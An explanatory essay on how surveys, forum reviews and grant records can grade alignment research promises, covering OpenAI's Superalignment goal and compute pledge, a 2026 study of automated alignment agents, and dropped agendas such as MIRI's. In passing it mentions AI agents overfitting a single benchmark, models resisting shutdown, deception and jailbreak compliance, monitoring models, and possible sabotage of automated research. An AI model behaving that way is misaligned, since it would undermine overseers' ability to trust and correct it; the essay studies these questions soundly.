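# What community reviews show about promised and delivered progress in alignment research

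## The three kinds of record and how each is made

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than any that exist today. Some of their work appears in academic papers, and a good deal appears on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical posts. Researchers often publish a plan before they have results, stating what they hope to work out and why it would make AI safer. Few people go back years later to grade those plans.

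Three kinds of public record allow a partial check on whether alignment research delivered the progress it promised. In November 2023 Gavin Leech and co-authors published the first "shallow review", a survey of who is working on what in technical AI safety, and new editions followed in 2024 and 2025. LessWrong runs an Annual Review, in which users reassess posts from an earlier year. Some funders of alignment research also publish their reasons for a grant, or a later account of what it produced. Nobody designed these records to score research plans, so what they can show about a researcher's plan depends heavily on how they are compiled.

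### Agendas and agent foundations

An alignment agenda is a line of research with a stated aim and a stated reason why achieving that aim would help. People in the field call this reason a theory of change, which lays out the steps that lead from the research to safer AI. An agenda may belong to one person, a team, or several teams that have never met.

The reviewers acknowledge that the boundaries of a research agenda are unclear. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the small research consultancy Arb Research, describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans many papers and organisations. Similar methods, similar aims, or just the social ties between a leader and some collaborators can hold an agenda together. Anthropic's "Circuits" work, which traces the computations inside a neural network, is at the coherent end of the range. "Iterative alignment", the routine tuning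 of models by the companies that sell them, is at the other end and has no leader or manifesto. In 2023 Leech had to write the assumptions behind iterative alignment himself. He labelled them "imputed" and added that he hadn't seen any of the companies state the theory of change he was attributing to them. It would be unfair to hold those companies to a promise a reviewer wrote for them, so an entry in a shallow review isn't by itself proof that anyone promised anything.

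Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, meant to clarify what aligning a capable AI requires. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about a goal. Researchers leave out the hardware and training data and ask what would hold for any such system. For example, they ask how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and under what conditions an agent that rewrites its own code will produce a new version that keeps the old goals (the "tiling agents" problem). They also ask whether an agent with a goal can be corrigible, which means willing to let people correct it or switch it off, when being switched off would usually stop it from reaching the goal.

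Arb Research describes the theory of change for agent foundations in three steps. Researchers first come to understand optimisation and agency rigorously, whatever the system is made of. They then identify impossibility results and the conditions that any aligned system must meet. Eventually they use the theory to design architectures that stay safe when the system reflects on itself and changes itself. The word "eventually" is in the original, and it sets no deadline. A group could work for a decade on the first step, prove good theorems and have nothing to show on the third, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the agenda was late. This makes agent foundations a useful test for any method of checking promises.

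### The shallow reviews

From 2016 to 2021 a pseudonymous author, Larks, wrote a yearly review of the alignment literature, mainly to help donors choose between charities. In August 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland published a summary of what everyone in technical alignment was doing and why. Leech thought that by 2023 most surveys of the field were too old to guide anyone.

He also complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that almost nothing kept knowledge from being lost once somebody had it. There was no common knowledge of what people were working on, what they had abandoned and why, or which ideas were old ones under a new name. He had seen the active agendas change completely in the five years since he arrived. His remedy was an index so long that he expected readers to search it rather than read it through, for example to find out what had happened to an exciting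 idea from a conference.

Leech stated a single criterion for inclusion in the 2023 edition: "I've heard of it and >= 1 person was recently working on it". He left out governance and advocacy, secret work, and most work by academics who don't call it alignment. He drew entries from public documents or private correspondence where he could, and asked readers to report mistakes. A lone researcher got the same kind of entry as a large company's team, with estimates of staff and money to show the difference in size.

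Each entry in that edition follows a template. It starts with a one-sentence summary and the theory of change, then lists some names, an estimate of staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), some of the year's outputs (public papers, posts or tools), published critiques, funders and total resources. Another line lists five criteria, including operational security and commitment to the common good, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of the field, for judging whether a project can be trusted with dangerous work. Leech put a question mark against these criteria in many entries to remind readers how little people in the field know about each other.

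The Learning-Theoretic Agenda, which appears in all three editions, illustrates the template. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician, leads it. She wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs we would want, defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another, and translates between the AI's ontology (the concepts it uses to describe the world) and ours. She hopes to use this theory to derive requirements for a way of training AI. The agenda's theory of change begins with formal epistemology, the mathematics of how an agent ought to form beliefs.

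| Field | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Repair formal epistemology first, then use it to find a way of training an aligned AI | Repair formal epistemology in order to learn how to avoid deep problems in training | Same as in 2024 |
| Names | Vanessa Kosoy | Kosoy, Diffractor (a forum pseudonym) | Kosoy, Diffractor, Gergely Szücs |
| Estimated FTEs | 2 | 3 | 3 |
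| Outputs | 3 | 4, plus introductory lectures | 6 |
| Critiques | Matolcsi | Matolcsi | Matolcsi |
| "Orthodox problems" it might help with | No such field | 2 | 3 |
| Money | "?" | $123,000 announced for 2023–4 | No such field |

Those rows show that the agenda stayed alive for three years with a staff of two or three, produced something each year, and had a single critic whom the reviewers kept citing. Leech listed four funders in 2023, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit most closely associated with agent foundations. Arb Research listed four entirely different funders in 2025, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. The rows have no field for how far Kosoy has got. The template covers what people hope to do and what they published, and readers have to connect the two themselves.

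*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) includes a commenter's objection that the length of the list fools people into thinking there has been lots of progress. The review team disagreed that this was a reason to stop, but warned readers that "activity is not the same as progress".

The 2024 reviewers spent about an hour on each entry and did not claim to be specialists in most of the topics. They started from the previous year's list, removed agendas with no public outputs in 2024, and put those they knew to be inactive in an appendix called "Graveyard". To find new material, they searched the main machine-learning conferences and arXiv, the preprint server where most machine-learning papers appear. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum and went through the top 100 by readers' votes and by novelty. They wrote that their test for inclusion was "vibes", and that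 they mostly missed research without a manifesto because they were counting agendas. They dropped the Yudkowsky line as clutter. They also asked some outsiders to review the draft.

The 2024 edition added three fields. One names the "orthodox problems" an agenda could help with if it succeeded, using a list that David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, published in August 2023. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the survey's website, counts 24 agendas for "value is fragile and hard to specify" and 6 for "corrigibility is anti-natural". The other two fields adapt a grid by the researcher Richard Ngo. "Target case" records how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter. The cases range from an optimistic one, in which a model's written reasoning is faithful and dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, to a worst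 case in which models seek power and deceive their overseers from the start. "Broad approach" sorts agendas into engineering, the study of behaviour, the study of a model's internal algorithms, and mathematics or philosophy.

All of these labels are the reviewers' best guesses. Kosoy's 2024 entry has "worst-case" and "cognitive", and the format doesn't show whether she would use those terms. Labels also change between editions for mundane reasons, such as a change in terminology. The 2024 team filed weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones, under the optimistic case. The website page for the same agenda, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), has "Average Case". "Average-case" is Ngo's original name for the step that the 2024 team had called optimistic, so the new label doesn't indicate a change of outlook.

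The 2025 edition came out in December of that year and covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. Arb Research doubled the time to about two hours an entry and cast a much wider net:

- every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and all the papers of about 120 safety researchers;
- every Alignment Forum post, and every LessWrong post under the tag "AI";
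- several people's regular link collections, a year of Twitter in a less systematic way, and assorted conference and workshop pages.

The search produced more than 3,000 candidate links. A language model removed some and sorted the rest into provisional agendas. The team then reviewed and reclassified the links by hand. About 800 remained, compared with roughly 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research attributed the rise to both a more thorough search and a growing field, so it doesn't show that research has grown fourfold since 2023. The team then divided about 70 agendas among themselves. For most of those that seemed to have gone quiet or ended, they asked people involved whether the team had missed anything. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the draft of about 80 pages, and the team later asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew.

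The categories also changed. The 2023 edition sorted work by whether researchers were trying to understand existing models, control them, get AI to solve the problem, or build theory. For 2025, Arb Research mainly divided work into "black-box" work on a model's behaviour and "white-box" work on its internals, and sorted agendas more by type of solution and less by their charismatic leaders. The team split and merged agendas as they went, and they describe the result as specific to that year. Theory kept its own section, which includes agent foundations, tiling agents, corrigibility, natural abstractions and the Learning-Theoretic Agenda. The team stopped collecting funding figures, but they released the data and code, along with a spreadsheet and the website.

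Each edition can be corrected after publication, and many of the corrections come from the researchers it describes. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain's social instincts might inform AI design, commented under the 2024 edition that his entry from the year before was missing, and the team restored it. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, asked the team to set his staff estimate at 2, change his target case from worst-case to pessimistic, and remove one of the orthodox problems, since he hoped to clarify such problems rather than solve them. The team made the changes. An entry is therefore partly an outsider's description and partly the researcher's own, and the finished text doesn't mark who contributed which parts.

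The latest edition is from 2025. On the same schedule, the next would appear near the end of 2026, but a team member wrote in the 2025 edition's comments that they were thinking of replacing the annual version with one updated in real time. That would make it easier to find collaborators but harder to check old promises, unless the editors also keep dated copies.

### LessWrong's Annual Review

The Annual Review evaluates posts, so it covers a research agenda only through posts that describe the agenda or report its results. LessWrong's staff started it in late 2019 with posts from 2018. They reasoned that votes cast in the week a post appears reward novelty and timing, and that readers can judge a post better once they have seen whether anyone used its ideas.

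The review is delayed by design. Each December, the site opens a review of posts from the previous calendar year. Posts from 2024 became eligible in December 2025, and posts from 2025 should follow in December 2026. A post published at the end of a year therefore waits about eleven months, while one published in January waits almost two years.

The process has three stages. Users first nominate posts by voting for them, and a post needs more than one nomination vote to advance. Over the following weeks, anyone can write a review, which is a public comment on how the post has held up. Authors may review their own work. Posts with no reviews drop out, and the rest go to a final vote, usually in the second half of January. Each voter has a limited number of points, and doubling a vote's strength takes more than twice as many points, so putting them all behind one post gives less total voting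 strength than spreading them out. The site then publishes a ranking.

The written reviews are usually more useful than the rank for tracing the history of an agenda. A reviewer can explain which claim failed or which idea other people picked up, while the rank only combines the votes of everyone who took part, across posts on alignment and other topics.

### Grant write-ups

A grant write-up is a funder's published explanation of why it made a grant, or its later account of what the grant produced. The first kind is far more common. Funders write it at about the time of the decision, so it can record what an informed outsider expected of a project before there were results.

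Funders vary a lot in how much they publish about their grants. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. It has a public page for most of its grants, listing the recipient, amount and purpose. On some older pages, staff also explain their reasoning at length, including their reservations. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants to individuals and young projects, has published payout reports with explanations ranging from one line to several pages per grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly publishes recipients and amounts.

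Follow-ups are rarer and tend to come from the recipients. Manifund, a platform where applicants post their proposals publicly, comes closest to a complete record of each grant. Donors can explain in the comments why they gave, and Manifund asks recipients to post progress updates and a closing report on the same page, so readers can compare them with the original proposal.

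## What counts as a promise that can be graded

Comparing a result with a proposal works only if the applicant wrote something that a result could contradict. Alignment researchers often don't do this, at least in the places where outsiders look first. Part of the problem is that people use "promise" for four different kinds of statement. The examples in this table come from an invented researcher who studies corrigibility.

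| Kind of statement | What the researcher might write (invented) | What a grader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hope about eventual impact | "This work could help people keep control of advanced AI." | Almost nothing, since no outcome rules it out |
| Theory of change | "If we learn when an agent accepts correction, engineers can train for those conditions." | Whether the steps make sense, and whether anyone has taken them |
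| Milestone with a completion test | "We will prove that one class of agents never resists shutdown, and two outside mathematicians will check the proof." | Whether the proof exists and the mathematicians accepted it |
| Forecast with a probability and a date | "There is a 70% chance that we will have the checked proof by the end of 2027." | Whether it happened in time and, over many forecasts, whether the probabilities were right |

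Real statements mix these kinds. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Alex Altair's theory of change is to generalise theorems, then formalise concepts from agent foundations, and then "hopefully assist other projects through increased understanding". He could turn the mathematical steps into milestones by naming the theorems, but helping other projects is a hope that depends on people he doesn't control. The dependence on others is clearer in the entry for Andrew Saxe's lab, which studies how neural networks learn, mainly for insights into biology. Its theory of change ends with "someone else uses this work to do something safety related", and it would be unfair to mark Saxe down if nobody does.

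The shallow reviews' template has a field for the theory of change but none for milestones or forecasts, so readers can't see what a team had planned to finish by the time of the review. One 2024 entry comes close to recording milestones. It quotes the AI company Conjecture, which divides its roadmap into phases, as claiming to have done "a fair amount of work" on Phases 4 and 5. But this doesn't show that either phase was finished, and the entry gives no test for finishing one.

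A grader has to go back to the announcements, papers and proposals where researchers made their commitments. Some theorists make this easier by publishing dated plans, as John Wentworth has done most years. Some funders also wrote down what they expected from a grant.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are the easiest of these statements to score, because the forecaster supplies both a number and a deadline. A person is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. A common way to score a set of forecasts is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

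Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between p and o, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

A hypothetical researcher gives three results chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the second result is achieved. Her squared errors are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, which average about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by giving each result a 0.5 chance.

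Even so, her score isn't good evidence that she is badly calibrated. If her three probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes were independent, she would still score this badly or worse about 30% of the time. Ten forecasts wouldn't be much better. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten events an 80% chance will see six or fewer of them happen about one time in eight. An overconfident person whose "80%" events really happen 60% of the time will see eight or more of them happen about one time in six. The Brier score also measures more than calibration. Someone who says 0.5 about every question, when half of them come true, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

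Vague wording makes this worse because a grader has to choose the value of o. Suppose the 0.8 forecast was that the researcher would make "substantial progress" on a problem. A generous grader could decide that she did, which would improve her score from 0.30 to 0.10 without any new evidence.

A researcher who works for years towards one or two large results will rarely make enough forecasts to test for overconfidence. Pooling forecasts from dozens of agendas could show whether the field as a whole is overconfident, but a funder still wouldn't know which researchers are.

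### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a public commitment with a deadline. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike announced a new team to work out how to make superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than humans, follow human intent. Existing methods rely on people to supervise the AI, and people won't be able to reliably supervise a system that much smarter than they are.

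Their plan was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power (compute) to scale up its work. To align that first automated researcher, they set out three jobs:

- develop a training method for tasks that humans find hard to evaluate, partly by having AI systems help with the evaluation;
- check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internals;
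- deliberately train misaligned models, to confirm that the checks catch them.

The announcement gives two versions of the goal. In the opening lines, the goal is to "solve this problem within four years", while further down it is to solve "the core technical challenges" in that time. Under the narrower version, OpenAI could claim success with much work left to do. Later that month, the introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, described the goal as solving alignment for superintelligent AIs in four years, without limiting it to the core technical challenges.

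OpenAI set a deadline for its milestone but only a loose test of whether it had been met. In a footnote, Sutskever and Leike wrote that solving the problem includes providing evidence and arguments that convince "the machine learning and safety ...", but they didn't specify who would speak for that community or how many of its members would have to agree. They also gave no probability of success that anyone could score later. They called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said they were optimistic, though success wasn't guaranteed.

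OpenAI also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". When Leech compiled the first shallow review that November, he estimated the team at about 30 FTEs, with a question mark, and listed the pledge under its resources, valuing it at about $100 million of compute. The entry doesn't mention the four-year deadline.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that Sutskever and Leike had left and that OpenAI was reassigning the remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it never received anything close to the 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike had already complained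 publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first with the bulk at the end. At an even pace, the team would have received only about a fifth of the total by the time it closed, so falling short of the full 20% by then doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. In its announcement, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", with many teams contributing, so it could also try to count work elsewhere in the company. Still, a company that keeps turning down its main alignment team's requests looks unlikely to deliver most of the compute later.

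The 2024 shallow review retitled the Superalignment entry "Automated Alignment Research" but kept the old one-sentence summary, "be ready to align a human-level automated alignment researcher". The entry still listed Leike, who was by then at Anthropic, a rival AI company. It gave an estimate of 10–50 FTEs and included only one output. The review's Graveyard section listed "The name 'OpenAI Superalignment Team'".

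A commenter asked whether the team itself was gone or only its name. One of the reviewers replied that the staff had changed, though with meaningful overlap among the people continuing the agenda. The commenter answered that, judging from press coverage, OpenAI had dissolved the team completely, and that they hadn't seen any new work from OpenAI aimed at building a human-level automated alignment researcher. The reviewer thought OpenAI's Alignment Science group was continuing something relevant, but said the main claim was that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda. The commenter agreed and dropped the objection, and the line in the Graveyard still mentions only the name.

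The two of them settled whether the agenda was alive, which is a different question from whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Other people can take over the agenda, but their work doesn't fulfill OpenAI's promise. If Anthropic solved the core technical challenges by July 2027 without OpenAI's help, the agenda would have succeeded, but OpenAI still wouldn't have done what it set out to do.

### Automated alignment research in 2026

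Anthropic has since tested the idea. In an early experiment, it gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to work, a forum for sharing findings and a server that scored their ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader study in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement in its first sentence.

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained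 a small public model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent posted the score to a shared forum before trying again.

Chen and colleagues tested the top-ranked method on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on, and it improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, they collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while the methods six researchers proposed closed 20%.

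The comparison favors the agents. They could revise their methods after seeing a score, and the human researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

Another part of the study comes closer to the 2023 plan, because a weaker AI tries to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That is impressive, but the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Sutskever and Leike were thinking about a much larger gap, between a roughly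 human-level researcher and a superintelligence. Sonnet could also only create training data, not propose new training methods.

The study also leaves out the hardest part of OpenAI's plan, a training method for tasks that humans struggle to evaluate. Chen and colleagues deliberately picked tasks where benchmarks or automated audits can show whether a fix works. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They published the work under two titles, and the narrower one, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), fits the evidence better.

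Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about tasks that are hard to supervise. They argue that automated research could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. This could happen even if no AI is sabotaging the work, and it would leave people confident that they had aligned a system when they hadn't. Their argument also shows a weakness in OpenAI's footnote, because convincing the research community shows that a problem is solved only if the community can spot the mistakes.

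### A fair grade before July 2027

By early October 2026, 39 of the 48 months had passed, so the fair grade for the main goal is "not met and not yet due". OpenAI has since written that robustly aligning and controlling superintelligent systems "requires more technical work". In January 2026, Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He cautions in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

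The footnote's test would also fail today, because prominent people in the field remain unconvinced. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for Anthropic staff. Its author thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but still considers the problem hard and unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that alignment is improving, but not enough to match the higher stakes that come with more capable models.

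The compute pledge deserves a separate grade. "Probably broken" seems right, though OpenAI never defined the pledge well enough for an outsider to be sure. OpenAI didn't break a promise by closing the team, because it hadn't promised to keep it open. But the closure ended what OpenAI had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem, which makes success by the deadline less likely.

Because OpenAI's own test was so loose, outsiders wrote others:

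- On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* uses a deadline of 30 June 2027. In June 2026 the forecast stood at 1%, from 218 forecasters.
- On Manifold, where users bet on questions that other users write, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* set a deadline at the start of 2027. The question's author admitted that the criteria were subjective, and the market closed as "no" on a 17 May, months or more before the deadline.
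- *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, also on Manifold, turns on whether OpenAI admits that it hasn't solved the problem.

These tests can suggest different conclusions. If July 2027 passes and OpenAI says nothing, the Metaculus question resolves "no" because OpenAI didn't announce success, which looks like a missed goal. Continued silence would also give a "no" on the question about admitting failure, but that result looks as if OpenAI had no failure to admit.

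We can't compute a Brier score for OpenAI because "optimistic" isn't a probability. If Sutskever and Leike had said 50% and the goal went unmet, their squared error would be 0.25, or 0.01 if they had said 10%. In either case, we could learn very little about their calibration from a single event.

### Whether exploratory theory should have milestones

OpenAI described superintelligence alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" that it could study with experiments on existing models. Theorists can reasonably object to working to the same kind of schedule. In agent foundations, much of the work is finding out which question to ask. A researcher might commit to a theorem in January and discover by June that one of its definitions is wrong. Dropping the theorem would then be good judgement, but it would look like failure on a scorecard. Altair's aim of clarifying alignment problems,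 for example, is hard to turn into a completion test without making it trivial.

Milestones can also distort the work by drawing people towards results they already know how to get. Chen and colleagues saw a version of this when their agents optimised for only one benchmark and the improvement didn't generalise. Researchers differ from these agents, but a theorist whose funding depends on one theorem has a similar incentive.

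This objection is strongest for researchers who haven't published a plan, and the shallow reviews mostly leave them out. It is weaker for someone who has published a manifesto, because they have already told readers and funders why the work should matter.

A theorist who declines to schedule discoveries can still state what would change their mind, such as a counterexample, a proof that the goal is impossible, or a long stretch without progress. Some agendas are already close to this. Wentworth and others who work on natural abstractions are testing the hypothesis that many kinds of mind learn to use similar concepts. If capable AI systems kept turning out to use incompatible concepts, that would count against the agenda, and the researchers could say in advance how much of this evidence would change their minds. Vincent Conitzer's group FOCAL, which works on game theory for AI, submitted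 a criticism of itself to the 2024 edition: "our theory of change is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". The group could also say what evidence would lead it to work on something else.

Writing the condition down early matters as much as choosing it well. Chen and colleagues froze each agent's description of its method before any results came in, so that nobody could reinterpret the finding afterwards. A theorist could get much of the same protection by stating the condition in a dated post.

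A condition for dropping an approach is weaker than a milestone. A funder can use it to decide when to stop, but not to measure how far the researcher has got. Researchers can also word it so that nothing ever triggers it, or keep asking for another year. Adding a date helps with both problems. Suppose a theorist writes that she will drop an approach unless somebody extends its main result to agents with limited computing power by the end of 2028. She hasn't promised a discovery, but anyone can check in 2029 whether she dropped it.

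## Going quiet and being declared inactive

Theorists rarely announce that they have given up on an approach. More often they stop publishing posts and papers about it, and outsiders have to guess why. The shallow reviews are the closest thing the field has to a record of which agendas have ended, so it matters how much evidence the reviewers had before they removed an agenda from the list.

### Live, quiet and inactive

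An agenda is live if the reviewers listed it as something people were working on. It is quiet if the people behind it published nothing in the period under review, whether or not they kept working in private. It is inactive if someone knows that the work has stopped. An inactive agenda can still have new papers, because a paper may come out months after its author stopped working on it.

For the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), Leech accepted agendas that had published nothing, as long as somebody was working on them. The 2024 team required publication. They moved agendas that had published nothing that year to a separate list, "Agendas without public outputs this year", and kept the Graveyard for those they knew to be inactive.

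A reviewer can put an agenda on the no-outputs list after a quick search that finds nothing, but listing it in the Graveyard requires somebody to know that the work ended. A funder who treats both lists as "dead agendas" is therefore reading too much into the no-outputs list.

Under the publication test, Cavendish Labs has a live entry in the 2024 edition because it had published papers, although the reviewers put question marks where its summary and theory of change should be. Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight" is on the no-outputs list, even though its aim was easy to state. The plan was to train a model to reason in readable language, then check that reasoning for anything dangerous. The list also includes Tensor Programs, a mathematical theory of very wide neural networks that the reviewers associated with the AI company xAI.

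Leech's looser rule allows a small test of whether a silent year usually means that an agenda is dying. Six of his live entries in 2023 had a question mark or "Nothing public" in place of outputs. If silence usually does mean that, most of the six should have disappeared by the next edition.

| Live in 2023 with no known outputs | People Leech named | What the 2024 reviewers listed |
|---|---|---|
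| ARC Theory | Paul Christiano, Mark Xu | Five outputs |
| Conjecture's cognitive emulation | Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour | A programming language, a roadmap and a claim of further work |
| DeepMind's scalable alignment team | Geoffrey Irving | More work on debate, in which AIs argue and a human judges |
| Behavior alignment theory | Marcus Hutter, Michael Cohen, Michael Osborne | Three outputs on corrigibility |
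| Supervising AIs improving AIs | Quintin Pope, Jacques Thibodeau and two others | Five outputs on using AI to supervise AI |
| A disempowerment formalism | Damiano Fornasiere, Pietro Greiner | No live entry |

Five of the six had outputs a year later, but this supports patience less strongly than it seems to, because only ARC Theory and Conjecture are clear cases of the same group publishing again. Part of the evidence for Conjecture is its own statement that it had done a lot of work.

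DeepMind's team had probably never gone quiet. In the same 2023 edition, Leech listed a paper on "doubly-efficient debate" under DeepMind's other alignment entry, though Irving co-wrote it. The three 2024 outputs under behavior alignment theory came from researchers Leech hadn't named in 2023. The outputs under "Supervising AIs improving AIs" were mostly papers from large AI companies that would fit just as well under other headings. So an entry can become active again because a reviewer files other people's work under it.

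### What the inactive lists contain

Leech listed 17 items in the 2023 Graveyard without sorting them. His remarks beside some of them show that they ended in very different ways, and that some may not have ended at all.

| What seems to have happened | Items in the 2023 Graveyard |
|---|---|
| The work continued under another name or within another agenda | Iterated amplification, debate, impact measures, HCH, provably beneficial AI |
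| The idea became part of how everyone uses language models | Oracle AI, tool AI |
| The researchers got their main result | Logical inductors |
| One group stopped, though others may have continued | "MIRI youngbloods", EleutherAI's "accelerating alignment" project |
| Leech named no successor | Market-making, quantilizers, automation of semantic interpretability |
| Leech was unsure | Ambitious value learning, Redwood's interpretability work, aligning narrowly superhuman models, robots that communicate their objectives |

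Logical inductors are in the Graveyard because the work succeeded. In 2016, MIRI researchers defined a standard for reasoning well about unproven mathematical claims and found an algorithm that meets it. Counting Graveyard items as failures would put this work in the same category as ideas that nobody managed to develop.

Quantilizers went out of use, but people kept working on the problem they were meant to solve. A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might plausibly take, instead of searching for the single best action. The hope is that this will avoid the bizarre extremes a perfect optimiser might find. Leech retired quantilizers but kept a live entry for "mild optimisation", the broader project of building AI that doesn't push its goal to the limit. In 2024 the reviewers named Jessica Taylor, who had proposed quantilizers, among the researchers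 in that project.

Even a note that an agenda "is now called" something else can be wrong. Leech wrote that debate had become "Critiques and ERO", with ERO apparently short for externalised reasoning oversight. The next edition put externalised reasoning oversight on the no-outputs list, while Anthropic and DeepMind researchers were still publishing papers with "debate" in the title.

In the comments, a reader was surprised not to find iterated amplification on the live list. The proposal is to let an overseer consult many copies of an AI, train a new AI to match what that whole team can do, and then repeat the process with the new AI. One of the reviewers replied that it was listed under its initials, IDA, but that people now mostly talked about scalable oversight, recursive reward modelling and critiques.

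The reader objected that iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling aren't the same thing. Iterated amplification can in principle run without a human once it has a weak aligned AI to start from, while recursive reward modelling keeps a human in the process and uses AIs to help them judge results. The reader also pointed out that scalable oversight is the name of the problem both proposals try to solve. If this is right, a successor agenda could do well without showing that the original claim was true, and a grader who followed Leech's arrow would credit the wrong proposal.

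The 2024 Graveyard lists mostly organisations, teams and people, whereas the 2023 one lists mostly ideas. The 2024 entries include "Old-school OpenAI", MIRI Agent Foundations, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed that year. Under "Old-school OpenAI", the reviewers named 14 people. At least four of them (Jan Leike, Jacob Hilton, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo) had left OpenAI but appear elsewhere in the same edition as active alignment researchers.

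The reviewers also listed "Krueger Lab Cambridge" as inactive, but David Krueger's lab had changed universities and had a live entry at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. The last item on the reviewers' list may be the most straightforward. In 2023, the Alignment of Complex Systems group had a live project on how language models interact with each other, with four staff and about $300,000. The reviewers listed the project as inactive in 2024, though the group's leader, Jan Kulveit, still had a live entry for another agenda, on how agents combine into larger agents.

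None of the 17 items from 2023 reappears by name in the 2024 Graveyard, so the list isn't a running total of inactive agendas. Comparing the lengths of the two lists wouldn't show whether agendas were becoming inactive faster.

### MIRI: a failed agenda and a closed team

MIRI's history is easy to misread because it ended two lines of research, in different years and for different reasons.

In 2017 MIRI began a new set of research directions. Its researchers wanted new foundations for building AI that would let people understand a system's reasoning better than they can understand a large neural network. In 2018 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, outlined these directions and announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default. Because of this policy, MIRI said little about the work for the next two years, and an outside reviewer could not have judged its progress by counting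 papers.

In its strategy update at the end of 2020, MIRI reported that its leaders thought the work had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. This is about as clear a verdict as any alignment agenda has received. Outsiders hadn't seen the research, so they could neither give such a verdict themselves nor check this one. The leaders might have given up on something promising, or the work might have been going badly long before they admitted it.

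The 2020 verdict didn't apply to MIRI's public work on agent foundations, which was a separate effort. Scott Garrabrant, who led much of that work, published two new frameworks in 2020 and 2021. In the later one, finite factored sets, he showed how to infer which events come first in time from which variables are independent of each other.

This second line ended at MIRI in 2024. That January, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it didn't expect alignment research to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Later that year it parted ways with the agent foundations team. The 2024 reviewers described MIRI as "a policy org now" and put "MIRI Agent Foundations" in the Graveyard, with the note "Some of them continue to work on alignment elsewhere."

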